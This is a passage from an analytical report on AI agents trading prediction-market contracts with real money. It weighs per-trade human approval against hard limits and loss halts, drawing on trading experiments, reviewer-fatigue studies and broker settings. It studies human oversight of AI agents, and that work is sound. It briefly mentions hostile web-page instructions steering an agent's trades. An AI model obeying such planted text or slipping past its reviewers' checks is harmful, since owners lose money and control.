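For the question of approval, the biggest gap is that there was no comparison group. Nobody ran the same models with a human who could reject trades, so the losses can't show that a human would have prevented them. Nor did anyone give $10,000 to six people. Many humans lose money on these markets too:

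- The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) attributes the losses largely to ordinary users having to trade against professionals.
- In a survey described in Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026), the title gives the main result.
- More than half of Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 midterms lost money, according to an analysis covered in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

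### The smaller losses on Polymarket

From 9 February, the same six models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves. They lost an average of 1.1% there in four weeks, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the design of the platform has a profound effect on results.

The reported 22.6% loss on Kalshi since 9 February is hard to reconcile with the other results. The average Kalshi account held $8,620 on 14 February and $7,605 on 9 March. If it lost 22.6% from 9 February, it must have started at about $9,830 and lost 12% in the first five days. However, the largest recorded loss for any account in a single session was 9%, and Claude's worst day was 2.6%. The average loss over all 57 days was 24.0%, so the 22.6% may have been calculated from January by mistake. A safer comparison is the 12% that the average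 Kalshi account lost after 14 February.

That still leaves a large difference, partly because the models traded so little on Polymarket. They made 481 trades there in four weeks, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi in eight. Grok 4.1 Fast made none, and its 0% return raises the average. If each Polymarket trade had lost as much as the average Kalshi trade, about $4.93, the average account would have lost 4%. Smaller stakes, fewer weather contracts, better choices or luck could explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't give the amounts staked on each exchange, so it isn't possible to separate these explanations.

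Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket, the highest rate in the test, but lost 1.85%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that win rate while its customers lost money.

### What newer models change

Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models with simulated money for three days in March. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% from five trades, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.11%, GLM-5 lost 4.09% and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. Three days is far too short for the results to mean much, and the simulation filled every order. The researchers planned a longer test of these models but do not appear to have published one.

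Better evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who found that some later models forecast slightly more accurately than the market price. If repeated forecasting errors caused most of the 16% to 31% losses in early 2026, a current model could do considerably better. Those losses are therefore a poor estimate of what an agent would lose today.

The rules that limit how a model trades may matter as much as the model. Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% in Prediction Arena but made money in Gu and colleagues' small Kalshi pilot a few weeks later. In the pilot, a formula set the stakes and the agent avoided markets closing within two days, which excludes most daily temperature contracts. Wang and colleagues' Raven-Agent, which also sets stakes and limits in code, was $53.92 ahead after 20 live predictions. The pilot and Raven-Agent's live record are both short, but Gemini's contrasting results are a reason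 not to attribute its whole loss to the model.

A stronger model doesn't help in every market. Barton and colleagues tested several leading models on 416 recorded situations from crypto trading and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions. The trades were short-term price bets, where a better model may have had little to discover.

### Polystrat's record

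Polystrat is the best-known consumer agent that trades on Polymarket without approval. Olas' launch notice of 9 February, *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026), presents it as a hands-off way to trade small amounts. About a month later, CoinDesk's *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* reported figures from Valory, the company behind Olas. The agents had made more than 4,200 trades, and the best trade had returned 376%. Over 37% of the agents were in profit, compared with less than half that share of human traders. Olas (2026) later put the total at nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets.

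These figures do not show that Polystrat makes money. If 37% of the agents were in profit, most were not, and the best single trade doesn't indicate the average return. The comparison with humans also favours the agents because they were new. A trader who bets $1 at even odds and wins 47.5% of the time loses five cents per bet on average, but has about a 40% chance of being ahead after 25 bets and only about a 15% chance after 400. So new agents and older human accounts could show roughly the gap that Valory reports even if they were equally bad at trading.

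There is little evidence from outside the company. Accrue's *olas-atatakai* is a tracking page for one Polymarket account whose name suggests that an Olas agent runs it, though this is unconfirmed. The account made 107 trades, won 66.3% of them and lost about $6, a return of −3.1%. Grok 4.20 showed the same pattern on a much larger scale. The tracker also lists a maximum fall of 432%, which is impossible for an account that doesn't borrow, so its other statistics may also be wrong.

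Results from other short trading records are mixed. Launch news published by MEXC, a crypto exchange, described three agents that traded on Polymarket by themselves. The agent based on Claude returned 29%, the one based on Gemini returned 12%, and the one based on GPT lost 19%. With only one account per agent, we can't tell whether a model was good or lucky. A company also has little reason to publicise a period in which every agent lost.

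### Studies of automated accounts

Larger studies of Polymarket wallets have the same weakness as Armani's count, because a wallet's trades don't show whether a script or a language model chose them. *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* cites the analytics site LayerHub as saying that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents, but doesn't explain how LayerHub identified them. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tests whether others can profitably copy successful wallets. It also groups wallets by six measures of trading behaviour, which separates trading styles but not the software behind them.

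Simple automation has made money for some traders and lost it for others. Chepkova cites an estimate that arbitrage traders took about $40 million from Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025 by exploiting inconsistent prices, which requires no forecasting. In *strategy deep-dive*, a developer writing as falsifylab describes a bot that bought YES whenever a signal appeared and sold at a fixed profit. It won about a third of its 104 trades and lost money every month, making only 58 cents for every dollar it lost. No single trade caused the failure, so there was no obvious moment for a person to step in.

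The label "AI agent" is also unreliable. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects with an AI tag and concluded that most of the agents do not execute trades on their own. In 11 projects with traceable treasuries, token buyers lost a combined $191.7 million, while the treasuries still held more than $30 million in paper gains. The buyers lost this money on the tokens themselves, not through an agent's bad trades with their funds.

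### Thousands of agents trading crypto

The largest record of agents trading their users' own money comes from a crypto tournament that Barton and colleagues ran in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts, and the model Qwen3-235B traded each one for 21 days in a market of 12 memecoins, speculative tokens usually based on internet jokes. The median account lost about half its value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. The tournament charged 2.3% on every trade and periodically eliminated the weakest token, so event contracts would not produce the same losses. Users withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so their combined money shrank far less than the median account.

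On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. A user reviewing one of those orders would have seen an ordinary purchase, because the danger came from so many agents buying at once. Users who gave their agents concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as was typical. Of the 87 who set limits with sliders and never used the chat, 41% made a profit. Careful users may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the limits caused the better results.

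In the same team's later system, which mostly used simulated accounts, agents often failed to keep their gains. Of 6,400 positions, 43% were ahead by at least 3% at some point in the first day, and about half of those closed at a loss. Rules that sold automatically at set prices would have recovered an average of 0.39% per position. This supports the suspicion that the Prediction Arena models were poor at deciding when to sell, and suggests that code could correct some of the problem without a human.

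### Which losses a reviewer could have stopped

A reviewer would have had the best chance of catching the large bets outside weather. Grok 4.20 lost $927.64 on an unusually large position in a subject where it had little track record, and a person could have seen both facts before the purchase. The limits suggested earlier, $200 per trade and $500 per event, would also have reduced the loss, even without a reviewer.

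The fall on 11 February would have been harder to prevent. Each order was within the 15% cap, and a reviewer who saw them one at a time could easily have accepted them all. Only someone looking at the whole account would have noticed that the positions were related.

To prevent most of the weather losses, a reviewer would have had to predict the next day's temperature better than Gemini 3 Pro did, several times a day. A person with a good weather service might have managed this, but giving the model the same data would have been simpler. Someone could also have looked at the results after a few weeks and banned weather contracts altogether, without having to review each order.

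Zhang and colleagues report the largest single loss for four of the accounts: $927.64, $500, $367.80 and $124.12. A human reviewer who rejected only those four trades would have reduced those four accounts' combined loss by roughly 22%, and almost half of that saving would have come from the $927.64 trade. A reviewer who rejected more trades would have prevented more losses but also blocked some winning trades.

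A loss halt would probably have saved more. If code had stopped new positions once an account was 15% below its peak, the six accounts would have lost about $6,000 less, or roughly 40% of their total losses, assuming the positions still open at that point broke even. These accounts kept losing, but a halt would have cost money if they had recovered. A human would have had to decide only once per account whether to let the agent start again.

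## The arguments for and against human approval of each trade

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the same trading agent with and without human approval of each trade. Both sides therefore rely on general reasoning and on evidence from other fields, such as coding agents, bail decisions and forecasting contests.

The closest comparison is *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which describes an agent that trades US stocks and options with simulated money at live prices. Each night the agent reviews its day and proposes changes to its own trading rules. For two and a half weeks in August 2026, each change needed approval from Zhang, the agent's sole operator, who approved four and rejected two. For the next five weeks, changes took effect as soon as they passed automatic checks. The checks blocked none of the 56 changes, but Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent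 had added, after a median of eight days.

A person will therefore reject some changes that pass every automatic check, but this doesn't show that rejecting them makes money. Zhang and Li do not report the account's return. They call the comparison "a natural experiment, not an experiment" and warn that a removed rule was not necessarily a bad one. Only twelve orders for individual trades went through the approval queue, and Zhang rejected one of them.

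### Orders that can't be recalled, and prices that move

The simplest argument for approval is that nobody can recall an order once it has filled. Correcting a mistaken order afterwards costs money, while stopping it beforehand only requires waiting for approval. The argument assumes that someone can recognise the mistake in advance and that the delay does little harm.

One reply is that the agent can usually sell what it bought. Suppose it bought the 320 YES contracts from the earlier example after misreading the rules, and YES cannot pay out. Holding the contracts to the end would lose the full $198 it paid, including the fee, while selling them at once would lose about $24. A person who finds the error soon after the purchase can therefore save most of what an approval step would have saved, if the bids are still there. Selling costs more in a thin market, and it cannot undo a transfer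 of the whole balance to somebody else's wallet.

This reply also depends on someone checking soon. Zhang once found that four strategies had gone unmonitored for days, with their protective sell rules switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. An approval step at least requires someone to look before the agent makes a trade.

The main objection to human approval is that prices move while the human decides. The usual evidence is the estimate in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) that arbitrage traders took about $40 million from Polymarket in the year to April 2025. The estimate is based on wallets that bought every side of a question for less than the guaranteed payout, or sold every side for more. About $10.6 million came from YES and NO contracts on the same question, and $29.0 million from groups of contracts of which exactly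 one would win. The most successful wallet made $2.0 million from 4,049 trades, or roughly $500 per trade.

The $40 million estimate may be far too high. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found only $291,424 for the same twelve months with a stricter method. Saguillo and colleagues grouped a wallet's purchases if they fell within about an hour of each other, which could include a trader who changed sides. Gebele and colleagues required a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or a conversion on the blockchain within about ten seconds of the purchase. They also excluded YES and NO pairs on the same question, so the two totals measure different things.

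Neither total shows how fast a trader had to be, so Gebele and colleagues replayed order books from April and May 2026. They found 624 periods in which prices were inconsistent by more than the fees. They could time 258 of these from start to finish, and nearly all of those belonged to a type with a median length of 16 seconds. The other 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the price gaps pay only when the event settles, so traders may have left the long ones open because the profit wasn't worth tying up the money.

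Human approval is useless for short-lived price gaps. Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the six August changes, ranging from 11 minutes to more than three days over a weekend. Even someone who answered a phone alert in a minute would miss a gap that lasted 16 seconds. A reviewer would also add little, because code can check whether a set of prices adds up to less than the payout.

Trades that depend on a forecast leave more time for human approval. If the agent puts a candidate's chance at 66% and the contract costs $0.60 six weeks before the election, its reasons for buying will usually still hold a few hours later. Waiting is still a disadvantage, because a limit order tends to go unfilled when good news has made the contract worth more and to fill when bad news has made it worth less.

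If the agent loses one good order in five this way, the wait costs about $2.69 per order, since the 320 contracts had an expected profit of $13.43. The cost would be much higher for a contract that closes tonight.

### Whether a second reader catches the mistake

A human reviewer might catch a misread rule or an order for the wrong side, but only if the approval screen shows enough to reveal the mistake, the reviewer looks for it, and the reviewer does not make the same mistake. The screen can easily show the rules and the side of the order, so catching these errors depends mainly on how carefully people look.

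*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied 36 programmers, who each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a planted defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The instructions had warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Similarly, an order based on a misread deadline can satisfy every limit set in code and still be wrong.

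The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out.

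A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. A reviewer who has just caught a bad trade may therefore check the next order carefully but soon become careless again.

Reviewers also tire when they get many requests. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission to act. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported an earlier figure of 93%. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless.

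Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked on a practice project with nothing of their own at stake, and traders might read more carefully when their own $200 is at risk. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a misread rule can look reasonable and may be harder to catch. Of these results, the strongest evidence against human approval is that the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed.

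Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. A thesis that explains how the agent read the rules is more like a plan, while "buy 320 YES at up to $0.62" is more like an individual permission request.

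Automation bias can also be fairly low. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants answered a question before seeing an AI system's advice. They then switched to a wrong answer because of the advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not count errors that people miss because the software doesn't flag them, and these are probably the greater danger for someone approving trades.

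The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra work. Reviewers could therefore accept more bad trades if they can approve a trade with one tap but have to write a reason to reject it.

A second model could read the rules instead, without the risk of fatigue, but in Kota's test of resolution rules, models often failed on the same questions. A human is most likely to help when there are few orders and enough time to read the rules for each one.

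### Whether the reviewer knows better than the agent

A human may know something that the agent doesn't. Zhang's two rejections in August are examples. After the shares of two chip companies rose, the agent proposed buying at closer to the new prices. Its reasoning was consistent and its proposals passed every check, but Zhang believed that the chip industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. The paper doesn't report whether waiting paid off.

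Such knowledge helps only if it is correct, the human recognises when it matters, and trading on it is legal. Studies of bail decisions suggest that most people overestimate how often they know better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When they overruled it, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse, and most made choices no better than random.

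*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, offers a possible explanation, which is that the successful judges are better at picking out what is relevant in the additional information they have. A trade reviewer who sees only the sources that the agent collected has no such additional information.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a small pilot study in which people made forecasts on 30 live Polymarket contracts, some without AI and others with a language model. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

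| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | n/a | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | n/a | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The people who used the model to check their own guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Their task differed slightly from approving a trade, where the reviewer checks the model's guess. Ming also grouped people afterwards by how they had worked, so the differences may come from the people rather than the method. Ming writes that the best group matched or exceeded the market, but its average score was slightly worse than the market's. No group was more accurate than the price on average, so the study gives little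 reason to expect ordinary people's vetoes to make money.

In the spring 2026 contest on Metaculus, nine of ten professional forecasters scored higher than every individual bot. A team of ten bots came within 1.25 points per question of the professionals' team, a difference that could be due to chance. Metaculus had chosen these professionals for their track records and gave them three days per question. Someone who approves trades on a phone between meetings has much less time and probably less skill.

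The reviewer's opinion may also depend heavily on the agent's. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. They gave the recommendation a weight of 0.55 to 0.65. Suppose a reviewer initially gives the event in the running example a probability of 0.58, below the 0.617 needed to buy YES on Kalshi. If they then see the agent's 0.70 and give it a weight of 0.65, their estimate rises to about 0.66 and they approve a trade they would have refused on their own.

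If a reviewer's vetoes are no better than random, they reduce a profitable agent's returns, because each one gives up the average profit per trade. If the agent is unprofitable, as all six Kalshi accounts in Prediction Arena were, random vetoes save money, but switching the agent off saves more. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that people who adjust business forecasts by hand can also add bias and overreaction.

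Human knowledge can still improve the forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when researchers repeated the studies. Markets that combined humans and AI had the lowest errors in sociology and political science, while human-only markets did best in psychology. In a combined market, a person's knowledge can move the forecast up or down, whereas a veto can only cancel a trade. An owner who knows something useful should therefore usually tell the agent before it makes its forecast.

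### Whether someone answerable has decided

Supporters of approval also argue that a person should be answerable for each decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), responsibility depends on being able to trace the system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the trade's thesis and the market's rules can meet that condition, but one who accepts forty orders in a short sitting does not. The log records the same approval for both.

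Opponents reply that approval can shift blame without adding control. If a trade goes wrong, the company that sells the agent can blame the user for approving it, and the user can blame the agent for recommending it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency to bail judges, lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision.

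An employee who approves trades with a company's money could react the same way. The objection is weaker for private users, who lose their own money no matter who is blamed. They can also be accountable without approving every order, because they fund the account, set its limits and can switch the agent off. The law will probably hold them responsible whether or not they approve each trade.

### Keeping losses small while the agent is unproven

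A new agent has no track record, and it may need several hundred settled forecasts to build one. Until then, human approval of each trade could keep losses small, provided the reviewer rejects enough bad trades or at least slows the agent down.

Hard limits provide much of the protection of human approval with less effort. A $200 cap applies at any hour, and as strictly to the thousandth order as to the first. An agent can also log forecasts without trading until it has a track record.

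But a cap limits only the size of a trade, so it allows a foolish $200 trade as well as a sensible one. Suppose an agent that starts with $10,000 repeatedly misreads deadlines and loses $198 each time. It can make this mistake eight times before a halt at a 15% loss stops it. A person who read the first few theses might have noticed the pattern, corrected the instructions and saved more than $1,000. The owner also learns from the theses what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, which is useful even if every trade in the first week wins.

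Approval doesn't catch errors that occur after the reviewer has accepted an order. In Zhang and Li's system, the broker's software once returned a success message without an order number. The agent recorded the orders as submitted although no trades existed, and it used up five rules that could each trigger only once. Zhang found the problem by reading the journal. A new agent therefore needs someone to compare its records with the account, whether or not anyone approves its orders.

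### A break-even sum

The value of review depends on how often the agent is wrong, what its mistakes cost and how many the reviewer catches. Suppose, using invented figures, that one trade in ten is bad and loses $200, while each of the others earns $25. The reviewer catches half the bad trades but also refuses a tenth of the good ones. For each trade, waiting costs $3 and the reviewer's time costs $4.

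gain from review = 0.10 × 0.50 × $200 − 0.90 × 0.10 × $25 − $3 − $4 = $0.75

Review prevents $10 of losses per trade and costs $9.25, for a net gain of $0.75. If tired reviewers catch only 30% of the bad trades, review prevents $6 of losses, for a net loss of $3.25. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average profit without review | Gain if review catches 50% | Gain if review catches 30% |
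|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | $2.50 | $0.75 | −$3.25 |
| Every sum except reviewer time is ten times larger | $25.00 | $43.50 | $3.50 |
| Waiting costs nothing | $2.50 | $3.75 | −$0.25 |
| A bad trade loses $100 | $12.50 | −$4.25 | −$6.25 |
| One trade in five is bad | −$20.00 | $11.00 | $3.00 |

Larger trades make review more worthwhile because reading the rules takes about as long for a $2,000 order as for a $200 one. With the original figures, the reviewer has to catch at least 46% of the bad trades to break even, but this falls to 28% when every sum except the cost of review is ten times larger.

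However, if a reviewer catches fewer than about 26% of bad trades, review loses money at any trade size, because the costs of waiting and of refusing good trades grow along with the savings. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39% of the hidden defects. At that rate, trade review would lose $1.36 per trade at the original size and gain about $22 at ten times that size. Both rates come from programming, and nobody has measured how often reviewers catch bad trades.

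The type of mistake matters as much as the size of the order. If the agent has misread the rules and YES cannot pay, it loses the full cost of the 320 contracts, about $200. If it has read the rules correctly but forecasts 0.66 when the right probability is 0.50, the same order loses only about $38 on average. Catching half of these forecasting mistakes would save less than $2 per trade, averaged over all trades, which doesn't cover the cost of the reviewer's time. For small orders, reviewers should spend their time checking the rules and the side of the trade instead of trying to improve the forecast.

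### Which trades to review

Having a person review every order is a poor use of their time when an agent trades often. In Prediction Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades on Kalshi in 57 days. At $4 per review, checking them all would have cost $3,544, more than the $2,590 the account lost. The reviewer would also have had more than fifteen requests a day, many of them for small weather contracts where a person had little to add.

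Human approval makes most sense for large orders on events that are days or weeks away, when the price is unlikely to move much during the review. It also suits an agent's first orders in an unfamiliar type of market, and orders that depend on a rule the reviewer understands well. An agent can place small, routine orders without approval, within hard limits, while a human checks the overall results from time to time. If an arbitrage opportunity lasts only seconds, the agent has to trade without approval or skip it.

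Orders that look suspicious need a different default, such as those where the forecast is far from the price or two models give different readings of the rules. If one in five of these trades is bad, they lose an average of $20 each without review and $9 each if the reviewer catches half of the bad ones. The reviewer would have to catch almost three quarters of the bad ones to make these trades profitable. The agent should hold such an order unless a human can resolve the specific doubt, for instance by finding the clause that settles how the deadline works. If the price won't last that long, the agent should skip the trade, because a missed good trade costs $25 and a bad trade costs $200.

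## Designing the approval step

The owner of a trading agent first has to decide whether a person will approve every order, only some orders, or a set of rules in advance. The rest of the design depends on that choice, because someone who approves rules needs different information from someone who approves a single order.

### Choosing what a person approves

Approving every order works for a new agent that trades a few times a week. An agent that trades fifteen times a day would soon exhaust its reviewer, so it needs either a threshold above which orders require approval or standing approval.

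The earlier break-even calculation, which uses invented figures, gives a rough threshold for review. A reviewer who catches half the bad trades saves $4.75 on a $200 order, or about 2.4 cents per dollar, before counting their time. That time costs $4 per order, so review pays for itself on orders above about $170. If the reviewer catches only 39% of the bad trades, the threshold rises to about $300.

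The approval threshold should apply to the total stake on an event. Otherwise, an agent could buy $200 of contracts in four orders of $50 without human approval.

Size is only one reason to involve a person. A workable policy for the $10,000 account has four rules, which the code applies in this order:

1. Code refuses an order that exceeds a hard limit, fails a pre-order check or involves a contract on the owner's block list. Nobody can override this from the approval screen.
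2. Code holds an order if the forecast is more than 15 points from the price, the price is within ten cents of $0 or $1, or two models read the rules differently. The order goes ahead only if a person resolves that particular doubt.
3. A person approves any order that would take the stake on one event above $150. They also approve every order in a type of market where they have reviewed fewer than 50 of the agent's orders.
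4. The agent places all other orders under standing approval.

The $150 threshold is slightly below the break-even size because the owner also learns from reading the agent's reasoning. These numbers are starting points that no study has tested.

### Standing approval on Public

Public announced its agents for Kalshi's markets on 23 September 2026, and they are a clear case of standing approval. A user describes a strategy in ordinary language. The software asks about missing details, such as how much money to commit, and turns the answers into a visual plan. Public (2026) tells users to review the description and the plan before activating it. Grigera Naón reports that the plan then runs as fixed code and can't trade outside the conditions the user accepted.

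According to Public's *Agents*, an approved plan runs the same way every time, but the conversation that produces it can vary. The same request could therefore lead to different plans, so the user has to check the plan itself.

Fixed code prevents several of the failures described earlier. The agent can't double its stake after a loss or trade in an unfamiliar market. Instructions on a hostile web page can't make it place a new trade, although false data could still trigger a condition in the plan.

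If the approved rule is flawed, the code will keep following it. Suppose the contract in the running example is on whether a company will launch a product by 31 January, and the user approves this rule: on any day when YES costs $0.60 or less, buy 100 contracts. The rule looks cautious because it has a maximum price. Then the company postpones the launch, the true probability falls to 0.20 and the price falls to $0.25. The code now buys 100 contracts a day, with an expected loss of $6.31 per purchase including Kalshi's fee, until somebody stops it. A minimum price, a limit on the total number of contracts and an end date would each have reduced the loss.

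One sample request in Public's guide is to invest another $5,000 in Nvidia whenever its shares fall 3% during the day. If that happened on ten days, the total invested would be $50,000. The guide does recommend explicit spending limits, and the software may prompt the user for one.

Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* states that once a plan is active, the company won't alert customers before a trade or wait for them to confirm it. The plan runs until the customer or Public stops it, and Public doesn't guarantee the price. The disclosure covers securities and cryptocurrency, so the terms for Kalshi contracts may differ. Customers receive a notice after each transaction and can run several agents on the same positions (Public's *Agents*). Two plans that are each sensible could therefore buy far more together than the customer intended.

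Before accepting a plan, the user should calculate the most it could spend if its condition were met every day. They should also check what it would do after bad news, since a rule that buys at low prices will often buy then.

### Confirmation settings in other products

The broker Webull lets ChatGPT, Claude or Grok prepare orders for event contracts, but the customer has to confirm each one in Webull's app or desktop program. This is safer than confirmation in the chat, because the model can't skip the step by failing to follow an instruction.

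Webull also has software that runs on the customer's own computer and, according to Webull, can place event-contract orders itself. In the Singapore version, which trades only US stocks and funds, the default limits are $10,000 and 1,000 units per order (Webull). If the same defaults applied to event contracts, the agent in the running example could spend about $600 on a single order, three times the suggested cap. By default, the software also allows every symbol and keeps no audit log.

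Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app in September, with approval of each trade switched on by default, though customers can switch it off at any time. Finder, a comparison site, reports that these agents can't yet trade event contracts and that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents such as Claude. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood's credit card for agents has separate settings for approving each purchase and for limiting monthly spending (Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*). A trading account needs both kinds of control, because a reviewer can approve many purchases that are each reasonable but add up to too much.

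| Product | What the person accepts | Event contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The plan, once | Yes, on Kalshi |
| Webull, through its hosted connection | Each order, in Webull's app | Yes |
| Webull, through software on the customer's computer | Whatever the customer's AI program asks about | Yes, in some regions |
| Robinhood's own agents | Each trade, unless the customer switches this off | Not yet |
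| Outside agents on Robinhood | Each trade, if the customer has the setting or the agent asks | Not yet |
| A crypto wallet whose key the agent holds | Nothing | Yes, on Polymarket |

The owner of a crypto wallet normally signs each transaction, but an agent that holds the private key can sign by itself. Even when a person signs, the wallet's window may show only the long number that Polymarket uses to identify each side of a contract, and the person can't tell from that number whether the order is for YES or NO. The owner should review the order on a screen that translates the number, and keep most of the money in a second wallet whose key the agent doesn't have.

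These settings control who sends the order, but they don't check whether the trade is a good one. US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) pointed out in a June letter that brokers' disclosures disclaim any supervision or auditing of outside agents. The customer therefore has to get the information needed to judge the trade from the approval request.

### What the approval request should contain

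A request such as "Buy 320 YES at up to $0.62?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. The next table shows a fuller request for the running example, with invented details about the product launch.

| Field | What the reviewer sees | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Side and payout | Buy 320 YES. They pay $320 if US customers can buy the product by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 January, and nothing otherwise | Wrong side or wrong event |
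| Rule text | "Announcements and pre-orders do not count", copied from the rules, with a link to the full text | Misread terms |
| Forecast and price | 66% after correction, 70% before it; YES costs $0.60 | A reversed probability or an old price |
| Contrary evidence | The company missed its last two launch dates | One-sided research |
| Sources | Two news reports, with dates; no private files | Old, copied or confidential information |
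| Maximum price | $0.62 | Paying more than the forecast justifies |
| Worst loss | $204 if all 320 contracts cost $0.62, or $198 at the current offers, both including the fee; no other money on this event | A stake that is too large |
| Exit price | Selling everything now would return about $173 | A market too thin to leave |
| Expiry | 30 minutes, or sooner if the offer moves by more than two cents | Approval of an outdated order |

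Code should fill in the side, quantity, prices and worst loss on the approval screen from the order. If the model writes these fields, the screen could show YES while the order buys NO. The screen should also show the market's rules word for word, since a summary can repeat the misreading that the reviewer is supposed to catch.

A cost of $204 would exceed the $200 cap. Code should therefore recalculate the cost from the latest offers just before sending the order, and reject the order if the total is above $200.

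The contrary evidence field is the hardest to fill well. A model that has just argued for YES may offer a weak objection. A separate model that sees the rules and the price, but not the thesis, should search for the best case for NO. If it finds nothing, the request should list where it looked.

The screen should show the payout condition and the rules first, then ask the reviewer for a rough probability before revealing the agent's forecast, because people who see an AI system's estimate tend to move more than halfway towards it. If the two probabilities differ widely, the reviewer has a reason to read the sources. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that AI agents lack tacit knowledge, and making an estimate first gives the reviewer a chance to use theirs, as long as it isn't confidential.

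Refusing should take as little effort as approving. The reviewer can choose a reason from a short list, but the software should accept a refusal without one.

Wang and colleagues published a record of the crude oil proposal discussed earlier, in which Raven-Agent suggested staking $1,812 on NO. It resembles an approval request and shows what a reviewer could catch. The agent started from the market's 65.4% chance that oil would reach $100 and lowered it in four steps:

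| Reason | Change | Chance of YES |
|---|---|---|
| The contract uses official settlement prices and ignores highs during the day | −20 points | 45.4% |
| Notes on the market's page mention oil only above "70+" | −17 points | 28.4% |
| Little time is left, and the agent found no hard evidence of a jump | −10 points | 18.4% |
| Traders' comments contain no new information | −0.4 points | 18.0% |

Every step favours NO. The largest one rests on a rule that other traders could also read, so the market price may already have reflected it. The second takes the oil price from notes from the market's page, when a current futures quote would have given it in seconds. The record also shows that the best bid and ask differed from the agent's snapshot of the market, yet the proposed stake stayed at 18.1% of the account. A reviewer could ask for the current oil price and a fresh order book without being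 an oil expert. A field for contrary evidence would have made the gap in the research more obvious.

### Exact terms, a time limit and no trade by default

Approval should apply to one exact order. When the reviewer accepts, the software saves the contract, side, quantity, maximum price, order type, expiry and a copy of the rules. Just before sending the order, code compares it with this record and rejects it if anything has changed. Without this check, the agent could get approval for 320 contracts at $0.62 and then send an order for 500 at $0.65, because of a bug or a new round of reasoning.

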